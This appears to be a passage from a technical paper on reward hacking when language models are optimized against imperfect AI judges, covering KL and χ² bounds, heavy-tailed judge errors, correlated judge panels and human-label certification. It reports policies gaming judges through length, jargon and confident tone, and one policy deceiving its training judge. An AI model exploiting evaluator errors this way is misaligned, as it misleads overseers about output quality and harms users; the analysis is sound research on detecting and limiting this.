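Increasing the divergence stops helping once it exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%. An experiment tested this with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It measured the best gold reward over all n up to 8,192. With noiseless labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation across dataset sizes. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted about equally well, but curves in √M and M fitted much worse.

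In all these studies the gold standard is a model, and in the work of Aouad and colleagues it also supplies the labels. Their ceiling limits how much of the labeller's reward a policy can gain from a given number of labels. When the labeller is a judge, the gain by human standards can be smaller than the gain in the judge's reward, or even negative.

### When the exponential average is infinite

If the judge's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, then E_ref[exp(λe)] is infinite for every λ > 0 and the variational inequality gives no bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no other proof could give one either, because a small KL divergence does not limit the error in this case.

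Their construction takes a heavy-tailed quantity, picks a threshold t and a constant c, and raises the probability of exceeding t to c/t. It multiplies the probabilities of all outcomes above t by one factor and those below t by another. The outcomes above t add at least c to the average, because each is larger than t and together they have probability c/t. The KL divergence is close to

(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P_ref(above t)]

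If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases while the average stays high. Since c can be any number, the average can be arbitrarily high.

The table shows this for c = 10 and two distributions of the judge's error. An error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the power law and exp(−t) under the exponential. The construction raises the average error from 1.5 to more than 16 under the power law and from 1 to 11 under the exponential.

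| Threshold t | Outputs beyond t after reweighting | KL, power law | C(π), power law | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10.0 |

With an exponential tail, the same increase always requires a KL divergence of about ten nats. With the power law, it requires almost none, but the coverage coefficient rises steeply, so a χ² penalty would still prevent the increase.

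The result carries over to language models because a reward depends only on the finished text, and any distribution over texts corresponds to some policy. If the human reward is light-tailed, the average human reward also hardly changes as the KL divergence vanishes. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high judge score, almost no divergence from π_ref and no benefit to people. In this case, the KL-regularized optimum doesn't exist because its scaling factor Z is infinite.

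Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also score highly, and that the training process determines which kind a developer gets. They think the bad outcome is likely when training holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. In a demonstration using PPO with such a target, they treated one model's score as the true utility and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The proxy reward passed one billion as the model filled its answers with "the". They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

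Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, measure the policy's shift by Rényi divergence, a family that includes ln C(π). Suppose the probability of an error larger than t falls like exp(−t^θ), where θ is 2 for a normal distribution and below 1 for a heavy tail. Their theorem, applied to the judge's error, then limits the average error under π to roughly the order of (ln C(π))^(1/θ). This can be far smaller than the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, which grows like √C(π), but using it requires knowing the shape of the tail. It also doesn't cover power laws, whose tails are heavier than exp(−t^θ) for every positive θ.

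### Light tails are not enough

The reassuring results depend on an assumption about how errors relate to human reward, which the heavy-tailed construction does not need. *Catastrophic Goodhart* states in Theorem 4 that when error and human reward are both light-tailed, and human reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average human reward without limit. The surrounding text also requires error and human reward to be independent, but the theorem's formal statement omits this condition. Without independence, the claim is false. For example, if the error is always −2 times the human reward, the judge's score is the human reward with its sign reversed, so optimizing the score steadily lowers the human reward.

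The proof in the appendix also has a gap. It splits the average human reward at the median judge score and then assumes that one of the resulting terms is infinite, but that term contains the same average the proof is meant to show is infinite. A direct argument works under slightly stronger conditions. When error and human reward are independent, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies probabilities by exp(r_H/β) · exp(e/β), and the second factor has no effect on the distribution of human reward. The policy therefore has the same distribution of human reward as one trained on r_H itself with the same β. If the averages of exp(λe) and exp(λr_H) are finite for every λ, this holds for every β, and the human reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

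Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimization, again assuming independence, which keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and large human rewards are sufficiently rarer than large errors, the average human reward returns to its level under π_ref, because a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, the average human reward grows without limit. An exponential tail gives a result between these two. For example, with a standard normal human reward and an exponential error of mean 1, the average human reward rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

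A footnote in the same paper shows that a little dependence between the judge's error and human reward is enough to undo the good case. In its example, human reward is standard normal. When it lies between −1 and 1, the judge adds normal noise with variance 4, and otherwise the judge is exactly right. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of human reward. Nearly all very high scores come from the noisy middle range, so average human reward stays bounded as selection for high scores gets stronger. The footnote gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because within the noisy range a higher human reward still makes a high score more likely. If the noise instead occurs only when human reward is between −2 and −1, selection drives the average to −1, below the starting average of 0.

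Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse dependence more systematically. They build on El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, who had shown that the tail of the discrepancy decides whether optimization is merely useless or harmful. When human reward and error are jointly normal with mean zero, and only outputs scoring above a high threshold m remain, the average human reward is close to

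m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of human reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, which makes the numerator positive. Human reward then grows without limit even though its correlation with the score among the remaining outputs tends to zero. They call this case benign.

The paper's abstract says that dependence doesn't change the outcome when both quantities are light-tailed, but the proof covers only jointly normal pairs that meet the variance condition. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, both quantities are still normal, but average human reward falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of judge score. The variant of the footnote's example with noise only between −2 and −1 meets the variance condition, with an error variance of about 0.54, but it still harms people because the pair is not jointly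 normal.

Their heavy-tailed example leaves people worse off than before, whereas in the independent case they end up where they started. Human reward is exponential with mean 1, and the error tends to be large when human reward is small. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², selecting for scores above 20 reduces the average human reward from 1 to about 0.0025. In this family of examples, human reward falls faster when the power-law tail is lighter, so how much people lose doesn't depend only on how heavy the tail is.

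### What the tails of reward models look like

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues used two reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The scores from a model based on Pythia 1.4B looked approximately normal, but the result for Starling 7B-alpha was ambiguous. Starling's scores did look approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy.

Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the study also included a search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best ones scored only moderately higher than ordinary text and were extremely improbable. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed a better exploit.

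More recent measurements also suggest light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports upper tails close to those of a normal distribution, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. They created heavy tails artificially for one experiment. However, *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimating the shape of a tail from evaluation data can produce false positives.

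A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't show whether that error depends on the response's true quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) is more informative about this because it separates correct from incorrect answers. It used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often had a larger variance. Best-of-n performance often levelled off or got worse as n grew.

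This pattern can occur even when scores are normally distributed. Suppose half of all responses are correct, and that scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct responses, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. Among responses that score above 2, 63% are correct, but the share falls to 26% above 4 and to less than 1% above 6. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested were light-tailed. They therefore suggest that dependence between error and utility, as in this example, is a likelier cause of the decline Gao and colleagues measured than extreme errors are.

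### Judges with bounded scores

The heavy-tailed theorem requires scores without an upper limit, but many judges use a fixed scale. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adapts tail estimation to scores between 0 and 1 by measuring how often a score falls close to 1. This frequency describes how quickly selection runs out of better-scoring responses, but not the judge's error.

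Keeping the judge's scores between 0 and 1 stops them from growing without limit, but the human reward may have no lower limit. An answer that leads someone to take a fatal dose is far worse than a useless one, and a judge whose lowest score is 0 can't reflect how much worse it is. If human losses are unbounded, so is the error r_J − r_H, and it can be heavy-tailed even though the scores are bounded. This extension is an argument, not a result from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, so it is worth checking against the policies that developers aim for.

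The argument only partly applies to the exact KL-regularized optimum. Its density ratios are at most exp(1/β), so its average harm is at most exp(1/β) times the average under π_ref (n times for best-of-n). A strong penalty therefore prevents harm from becoming arbitrarily large. At β = 0.1, however, the factor is about 22,000, which offers little protection if the judge gives harmful answers high scores.

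Theorems guarantee only a policy within some ε of the optimum, and the argument does work for such near-optimal policies. Any policy π falls short of the KL-regularized optimum π_β on the penalized objective by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β). If harm is heavy-tailed under π_ref, it is also heavy-tailed under π_β, because with bounded scores no response becomes less likely by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Kwa and colleagues' construction, applied to harm under π_β, then gives a policy that falls short by less than any given ε and has arbitrarily large average harm.

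For example, suppose harm under π_β follows the power law in the table above and β = 0.1. Raising the share of outputs with harm above 1,000 to 1% increases average harm by about 15 but lowers the penalized objective by only 0.015. Raising the share with harm above one million to 0.001% increases average harm by the same amount and lowers the objective by 0.00003. A theorem with ε = 0.02 permits both policies.

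This shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The judge gives no extra reward for greater harm, and none of these policies is the exact optimum. A model can also produce only finitely many texts of limited length, so harm has a maximum and the construction eventually stops. Its practical relevance depends on whether harm looks heavy-tailed over the range a model's outputs can reach. The score distributions above can't show whether it does, because a bounded judge gives similar scores to harms of very different sizes. Human ratings on a fixed scale would have the same problem.

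## When the judge's errors rise with its scores

The coverage and KL bounds both allow for the worst case, in which optimization moves probability toward the responses the judge overrates. How much probability moves to those responses depends on how the judge's error varies with its score among the responses the policy currently gives. For the KL-regularized optimum, this relationship determines exactly how fast the policy's responses get better or worse for people as optimization gets stronger.

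### The covariance identity

Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means stronger optimization. The policy is then

π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(t · r_J(y)) / Z_t

The derivative of ln Z_t with respect to t is the policy's current judge value, so

d ln π_t(y) / dt = r_J(y) − V_J(π_t)

A response becomes more likely as long as its score is above the policy's current average. For any quantity f, it follows that the average of f over the policy's outputs changes at the rate E_t[f · (r_J − V_J(π_t))]. This is the covariance of f and r_J under π_t, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. Taking f to be the human reward, and then the judge error, gives

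dV_H / dt = Cov_t(r_H, r_J)

d(V_J − V_H) / dt = Cov_t(e, r_J)

The two rates add up to the variance of the judge's score, so human value falls exactly when Cov_t(e, r_J) exceeds that variance. In that case, one extra point of judge score comes with more than one extra point of error on average.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive such formulas for several ways of selecting among sampled responses. For best-of-n, with n treated as continuous, their formula amounts to the covariance of the human reward with ln u, where u is the share of reference outputs that score below the response.

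In the three-response example, the human reward and the judge's score have a correlation of 0.994 on the reference policy's outputs. That correlation determines only the first row of this table.

| 1/β | Probability of the flawed response | Correlation of r_H and r_J | Rate of change of human value | Rate of change of the gap | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.0897 | 0.0005 | 0.500 |
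| 5 | 0.005 | 0.86 | 0.0152 | 0.0012 | 0.768 |
| 8.77 | 0.011 | 0.00 | 0.0000 | 0.0023 | 0.788 |
| 10 | 0.015 | −0.37 | −0.0014 | 0.0029 | 0.787 |
| 20 | 0.098 | −1.00 | −0.0142 | 0.0178 | 0.721 |
| 31 | 0.496 | −1.00 | −0.0400 | 0.0500 | 0.403 |
| 50 | 0.978 | −1.00 | −0.0035 | 0.0043 | 0.018 |

At first, most of the variation is between poor and good responses, which the judge ranks correctly. Optimization removes the poor responses, leaving variation between good and flawed ones, which the judge ranks in the wrong order. The correlation between judge scores and human value reaches zero when flawed responses make up only 1.1% of outputs. The policy's human value stays above the reference policy's until 1/β reaches about 28.5.

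With many prompts, the covariance in the identity is the covariance within each prompt, averaged over prompts, so a correlation computed over a whole validation set can be misleading. Suppose 90% of the variance in both scores comes from some prompts being easier than others, and the judge tracks this perfectly but scores responses to the same prompt at random. The overall correlation is 0.9, but optimizing against this judge doesn't make responses any better for people, because a policy can't choose its prompts.

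### A guarantee from correlation and distance

The correlation on reference outputs gives a guarantee if the policy stays close enough to π_ref. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward under a base policy. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulator that uses average speed as the proxy for short journeys. The optimized policy stops cars on the on-ramps so that highway traffic moves faster, and some drivers wait indefinitely.

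For a language model with π_ref as the base policy, their theorem is

[V_H(π) − V_H(π_ref)] / σ_H ≥ (1/ρ) · { [V_J(π) − V_J(π_ref)] / σ_J − √((1 − ρ²) · (C(π) − 1)) }

Here σ_H and σ_J are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π_ref, and C(π) − 1 is the χ² divergence. The policy must not give any response that π_ref cannot give.

The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π_ref. Subtracting ρ times the human reward from the judge's score leaves a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²) · (C(π) − 1)), the square root in the theorem. If the judge's average score rises by more than this many standard deviations, the average human reward must rise too.

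In the three-response example, the result is remarkably accurate.

| Policy | Guaranteed human value | Actual human value |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n = 9 | 0.769 | 0.792 |
| Best-of-n, n = 100 | 0.721 | 0.724 |
| Best-of-n, n = 1,000 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Judge-optimal | −0.001 | 0 |

The theorem guarantees an improvement over π_ref up to n = 470, and the actual human value drops below the reference level at n = 471. However, this calculation uses the exact correlation. A developer whose sample does not contain the flawed response would estimate ρ at 1. The square root would then be zero, and the theorem would appear to guarantee that any policy with a higher judge value is also better for people.

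The guarantee covers much less optimization when the correlation is lower. If the judge's scores are normally distributed under π_ref, the guarantee for the KL-regularized optimum ends at a KL divergence of about 1.4 nats for ρ = 0.9 and 0.42 nats for ρ = 0.6. The human reward may keep rising beyond that point, for example if it and the judge's score are jointly normal. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every ρ between 0 and 1 there are cases in which some policy improves both the human reward and the judge's score, but the bound is never above zero.

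The theorem gives a reason to maximize V_J minus σ_J√(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the χ² divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues tested χ² and KL penalties on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. At the best penalty weights, the true reward was 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the χ² penalty. The KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27 over five runs, so the difference between the penalties is small, but with either one, training improved on the base policy instead of making it much worse.

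### Distance alone does not rank the danger

A policy close to π_ref can be harmful even when one much farther away in a different direction is harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with examples small enough to check by hand.

The first example has three outputs, each with probability 1/3 under the reference policy. All three are worth 0 to people, but the judge scores the second output 1 and the others 0. A policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the reference policy and a gap of 0.15 between judge value and human value. A policy with probabilities 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15 has a divergence of 0.013 nats and a gap of 0.4. The first policy is farther from the reference policy, but its gap is smaller than the reference policy's gap of 1/3 because it gives less probability to the output that the judge overrates.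 The coverage coefficient is misleading in the same way, since it is 1.61 for the first policy and 1.03 for the second.

The second example has five outputs and two judges.

| Output | Probability under π_ref | Human reward | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
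| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates two rare outputs, while judge B's one serious mistake is on the most common output. Under π_ref, the correlation with the human reward is 0.93 for judge A and −0.43 for judge B. By the covariance identity, optimization therefore raises human value at first with judge A and lowers it from the start with judge B. Wahi's calculations show the same pattern. With judge A, KL-regularized optimization raises human value from 0.3085 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.398 at 1/β = 20. Best-of-n raises it to a peak of 0.680 and eventually lowers it to 0.1. With judge B, both methods lower human value from the start.

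Wahi also considers a more limited kind of optimization, as a stand-in for changing the prompt, which can only shift probability along one fixed feature of the outputs. At the largest shift allowed, optimizing against judge A gives a human value of 0.603, nearly double that of π_ref, while optimizing against judge B gives 0.042, which is a loss of most of π_ref's value. The policy for judge A is also almost three times as far from π_ref, at 1.22 nats compared with 0.44 for judge B.

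### Four possible courses

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways human value can change as optimization gets stronger. They distinguish the four by whether the true reward rises or falls with the judge's score among the lowest-scoring responses and among the highest-scoring ones.

| Course | Among the lowest scores, true reward | Among the highest scores, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | rises | rises |
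| Gain, then loss | rises | falls |
| Loss, then gain | falls | rises |
| Immediate loss | falls | falls |

The three-response example and judge A show a gain followed by a loss, while judge B shows an immediate loss. A loss can also come before a gain when a judge prefers the worse of two common responses but gives its highest score to a rare excellent one, and in that case stopping early would be a mistake.

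According to their Theorem 1, these are the only possibilities for best-of-n and similar methods, because human value can have at most one turning point. The theorem is stated for all bounded true rewards, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of judge score are worth 1, as are the top 0.1%, and all others are worth 0. Best-of-n then has a human value of 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it has more than one turning point. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion does hold if the true reward, as a function of the judge's score, has at most one turning point.

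The slope among the lowest scores also doesn't reliably predict how optimization starts. Best-of-n begins from all the reference policy's outputs, so the initial direction depends on the covariance over all of them.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made a proxy that equalled the true reward except among its top scores, where the two moved in opposite directions. Even when the disagreement affected only the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned softer selection method achieved a true reward 10% higher than best-of-n from about n = 50.

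### Why real errors follow optimization

Because the judge's score is the sum of the human reward and the error, the two rates of change can be rewritten as

dV_H / dt = Var_t(r_H) + Cov_t(e, r_H)

d(V_J − V_H) / dt = Var_t(e) + Cov_t(e, r_H)

Even an error unrelated to quality widens the gap between score and quality, because a high score partly reflects an error in the response's favour. Optimizing for the score makes responses worse for people only when the judge favours bad responses so strongly that the negative covariance between its error and quality outweighs the variance in quality. This condition is easier to meet later in training. Once the policy has stopped giving obviously bad answers, its responses differ less in quality, and differences in score depend more on what the judge mistakes for quality.

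A judge typically makes these mistakes by rewarding length, polished style and a confident tone. These features can raise the score on almost any prompt, so a policy needs to learn them only once, whereas it has to find better reasoning for each kind of problem. Confidence is particularly damaging because it raises scores most for wrong answers, which a hesitant tone would have exposed. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated prompt revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then passed 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

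Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded such surface features directly by training Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question with a proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero, as the covariance identity would predict for a score unrelated to correctness.

Although the average true reward stayed flat, the model's responses changed greatly. A correct answer earned a true reward of 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, so guessing and not answering earned almost the same average reward. On 320 test questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The responses grew until they reached the limit of 256 tokens, and the answer was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell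 whether the model had learned to avoid answering or simply ran out of room.

This small study used one model, one random seed and 476 training steps. The proxy was a hand-written formula that did not measure correctness, whereas a competent model judge would presumably have penalized a missing answer. The result shows how readily a policy adopts rewarded surface features, but it provides little evidence of how strongly real judges reward them.

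A judge can also share the policy's mistakes. Earlier studies had found that language models favour their own outputs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether they also favour the outputs of similar models. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured the similarity of two models by how much they agreed on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, beyond the agreement their accuracies would produce by chance.

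Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to resemble capable judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%).

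A judge that checks answers against what it learned in training will tend to accept any falsehood it learned there. A policy that shares training data with the judge is likely to produce such falsehoods already, and optimizing it against the judge makes them more common because they score better than correct answers the judge rejects. Goel and colleagues didn't train policies against their judges, so their study supports the claim that judges accept these falsehoods but not the claim that optimization makes them more common. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more similar errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger fraction of them with the policy.

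### Panels and second judges

A common remedy is to average several judges. If k judges have equally large errors with an average pairwise correlation c, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent judges. This number can never exceed 1/c, however many judges one adds.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged the logical relation between sentences in 1,000 pairs, each labeled by 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. All nine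 judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Other panels did somewhat better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another until they accounted for shared errors. Using a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized decision models made correlated errors, but could not determine whether shared training, unstated conventions or something else caused them.

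If judges' scores were as correlated as those of Kohli's panel and their errors had a mean of zero, averaging nine judges instead of using one would lower the root-mean-square error, and with it the coverage bound, by about a third. Nine independent judges would lower both by two thirds. But the panel's correlations were measured on ordinary test items, and a policy optimized against the panel will favour the responses that most of its members overrate.

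In the three-response example, suppose some judges on a panel give the flawed response a score of 1 and the others correctly give it 0. Its average score is then the share of judges who make the mistake. If that share is below 80%, the good response wins and the panel's optimal policy is also the best for people. Above 80%, the panel is as bad as a single judge. If the panel used the lowest score instead of the average, only one judge would need to recognize the flaw, but one judge's unfairly low score could also make a good response lose. In either case, the outcome depends on how many judges share this particular error. Their average correlation on reference outputs is almost no help in estimating that number, because the flawed response is so rare there.

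A second judge can also serve as a check that plays no part in training. Let e₁ be the training judge's error and e₂ the second judge's. The training judge's average error on the policy's outputs is exactly the difference between the two judges' values plus the average of e₂. If the judges agree, the difference is zero, but e₂ remains. As optimization against the first judge gets stronger, the average of e₂ changes at the rate

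Cov_t(e₂, r_H) + Cov_t(e₂, e₁)

The second judge remains as accurate as it was on reference outputs only if this sum stays near zero throughout. For that to happen, either its errors must be unrelated to both the training judge's errors and quality, or the two covariances must cancel. A judge left out of training can still share the relevant errors, as shown by the policy that deceived both its training judge and GPT-4.1.

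### Errors that do no harm

Much of a judge's error may be harmless. An offset that is constant or varies only by prompt doesn't covary with the score among responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't affect optimization. Errors that are independent of quality don't lower human value either, so a growing gap between the judge's score and human value doesn't by itself show that people are worse off.

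Independent errors do reduce the gain, because the policy diverges from π_ref partly on features that don't matter. If the two rewards are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, people get 60% of the gain that a perfect judge would deliver at the same KL divergence. This remaining gain supports using imperfect judges when their errors are independent of quality.

The judge's errors can look independent of the human reward on reference outputs but become correlated with it as the policy is optimized. In the three-response example, the correlation is −0.05 under π_ref, which a sample of 1,000 outputs would hardly distinguish from zero. At 1/β = 20 it is almost −1, because nearly every response is either good and correctly scored or worthless and overrated by a full point.

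## Measuring and correcting the gap with human labels

Evidence about π_ref gives little information about E_π[e], the judge's average error on the trained policy's outputs. A developer can estimate this error directly by stopping training, sampling the policy's outputs and asking people to score them. The calculation requires no density ratios or assumptions about tails, because the labelled outputs come from the trained policy itself.

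### Sample sizes for a fixed policy

Draw m prompts at random from those users send, sample one response to each from π, and collect a human score between 0 and 1 for each response. Assume for now that raters may be noisy but are right on average. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the average score is far from the policy's human value:

P(|average score − V_H(π)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mt²)

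Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives m = ln(40) / (2t²). For a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 738 labels. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels. The inequality holds for any distribution of scores and any distance from π_ref. The usual normal approximation requires at most 385 labels for the same margin, but it can fail when a few rare responses strongly affect the average.

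In the three-response example, the judge-optimal policy has a judge value of 1, but all 738 of its human scores would be 0, so its human value is at most 0.05. For best-of-1,000, the human scores would average about 0.29, which puts the upper limit on its human value near 0.34, clearly below the reference policy's 0.4998.

Developers usually save several versions of a policy, called checkpoints, during training and keep the best one. If they choose it by its human scores, its average score is probably too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and each checkpoint has 738 labels. The winner then looks about 0.02 better than it is. For all 20 confidence intervals to hold at once with 95% probability, each may fail with a probability of only 0.05/20, which raises the requirement from 738 to 1,337 labels per checkpoint, or 26,740 in total.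 It takes far fewer labels to choose a checkpoint by some other means, even by the judge's scores, and then collect 738 fresh labels for that one.

These labels certify V_H(π) for only one policy, one distribution of prompts and fixed sampling settings. To certify a gain over the reference policy, people must also score the reference policy's outputs. With 1,476 labels per policy, the estimated difference is accurate to ±0.05. A margin of ±0.2 is enough to show a gain of 0.29, like that of best-of-9 in the example, and requires only 93 labels per policy.

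Regret is harder to certify because it also depends on the best allowed policy, whose outputs nobody has sampled. If best-of-9 has an average score of 0.79, its human value is at least 0.74, but another policy's could be as high as 1. The labels therefore show only that regret is at most 0.26, when it is actually 0.008.

An average is also a poor measure of rare, severe failures. If a certain failure appears in none of m outputs, its rate could still be as high as about 3/m, which is 0.4% for 738 outputs. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 4,000 failures a day. Ruling out rates above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 outputs without a failure.

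After further training, the old measurement applies to the new policy only if it is close to the certified one. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss of human value to √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the two policies. An update of 0.005 nats could reduce human value by a further 0.05, and one of 0.5 nats could reduce it by 0.5. A developer who trains in ten rounds can instead certify the policy after each round with fresh labels. Each round needs 1,199 labels for all ten confidence intervals to hold at once.

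### Using judge scores to save labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many judge scores, and uses the human labels to remove the judge's bias. Let h be the human score of an output. People and the judge both score n outputs of the policy, and the judge alone scores N others. The estimator is

estimate of V_H(π) = (average r_J over the N outputs) + (average of h − r_J over the n outputs)

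The first average estimates V_J(π), and the second estimates −E_π[e], which is the correction that the three-term identity calls for. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the labelled outputs come from the same policy as the others. Its variance is

Var(r_J) / N + Var(h − r_J) / n

The first term is small because judge scores are cheap. The second is small if the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. If they don't, the method can be less accurate than the human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, describe the standard remedy, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ. The best choice is

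λ = Cov(h, r_J) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(r_J)]

With this λ and unlimited judge scores, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores on the policy's outputs. Without the judge scores, the same variance would require 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels. This factor is 1.6 for a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 for 0.9. A tenfold reduction in labels requires a correlation of about 0.95.

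Optimization can remove most of the saving in human labels. In the three-response example, judge and human scores have a correlation of 0.994 on π_ref's outputs, so each label combined with the judge's scores is as informative as about 90 labels alone. For best-of-9, the correlation is −0.29 and each label is equivalent to only 1.09. Nearly all the remaining variation in human scores comes from the flawed response, which the judge scores highest. Scores from a judge not used in training may correlate better with human scores. If that judge has its own biases, the estimate remains valid but saves fewer labels.

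### The limit on the saving

Dorner and colleagues prove how little a judge can save when it is no better than the model it evaluates. Their main theorem concerns yes-or-no scores from both people and judge. Let b be the share of the model's outputs that people approve, and let A be the share on which the judge agrees with them. If

0.5 ≤ A ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5, so judge scores can at most double the value of each human label. No unbiased estimator can do better if it uses only the n pairs of scores and the N extra judge scores, without modelling how they depend on the prompt. The limit holds however many outputs the judge scores.

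The reason is that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad outputs. Suppose people approve 90% of outputs and the judge agrees with them on 90% of all outputs. If the judge rejects every bad output and an equal number of good ones, each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.8 labels used alone. If it misses half of the bad outputs and wrongly rejects as many good ones, each is worth 1.25.

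The condition A ≤ b compares the ability to judge an answer with the ability to produce one, so Dorner and colleagues apply it to tasks where the two are about equally hard. With yes-or-no questions, A is the judge's own accuracy. A large judge evaluating a small policy can violate the condition. For example, if people approve 60% of the policy's outputs and the judge agrees with them on 85%, A exceeds b and the theorem's limit of two does not apply.

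For judges with graded scores between 0 and 1, Dorner and colleagues prove the factor of two only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased estimator. The proof still requires yes-or-no human scores, and its condition applies to the judge's scores after they are recalibrated as probabilities of approval. They also show that a judge that makes a fraction f as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of a label by at most 2/f. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes could therefore save up to 90% of the labels.

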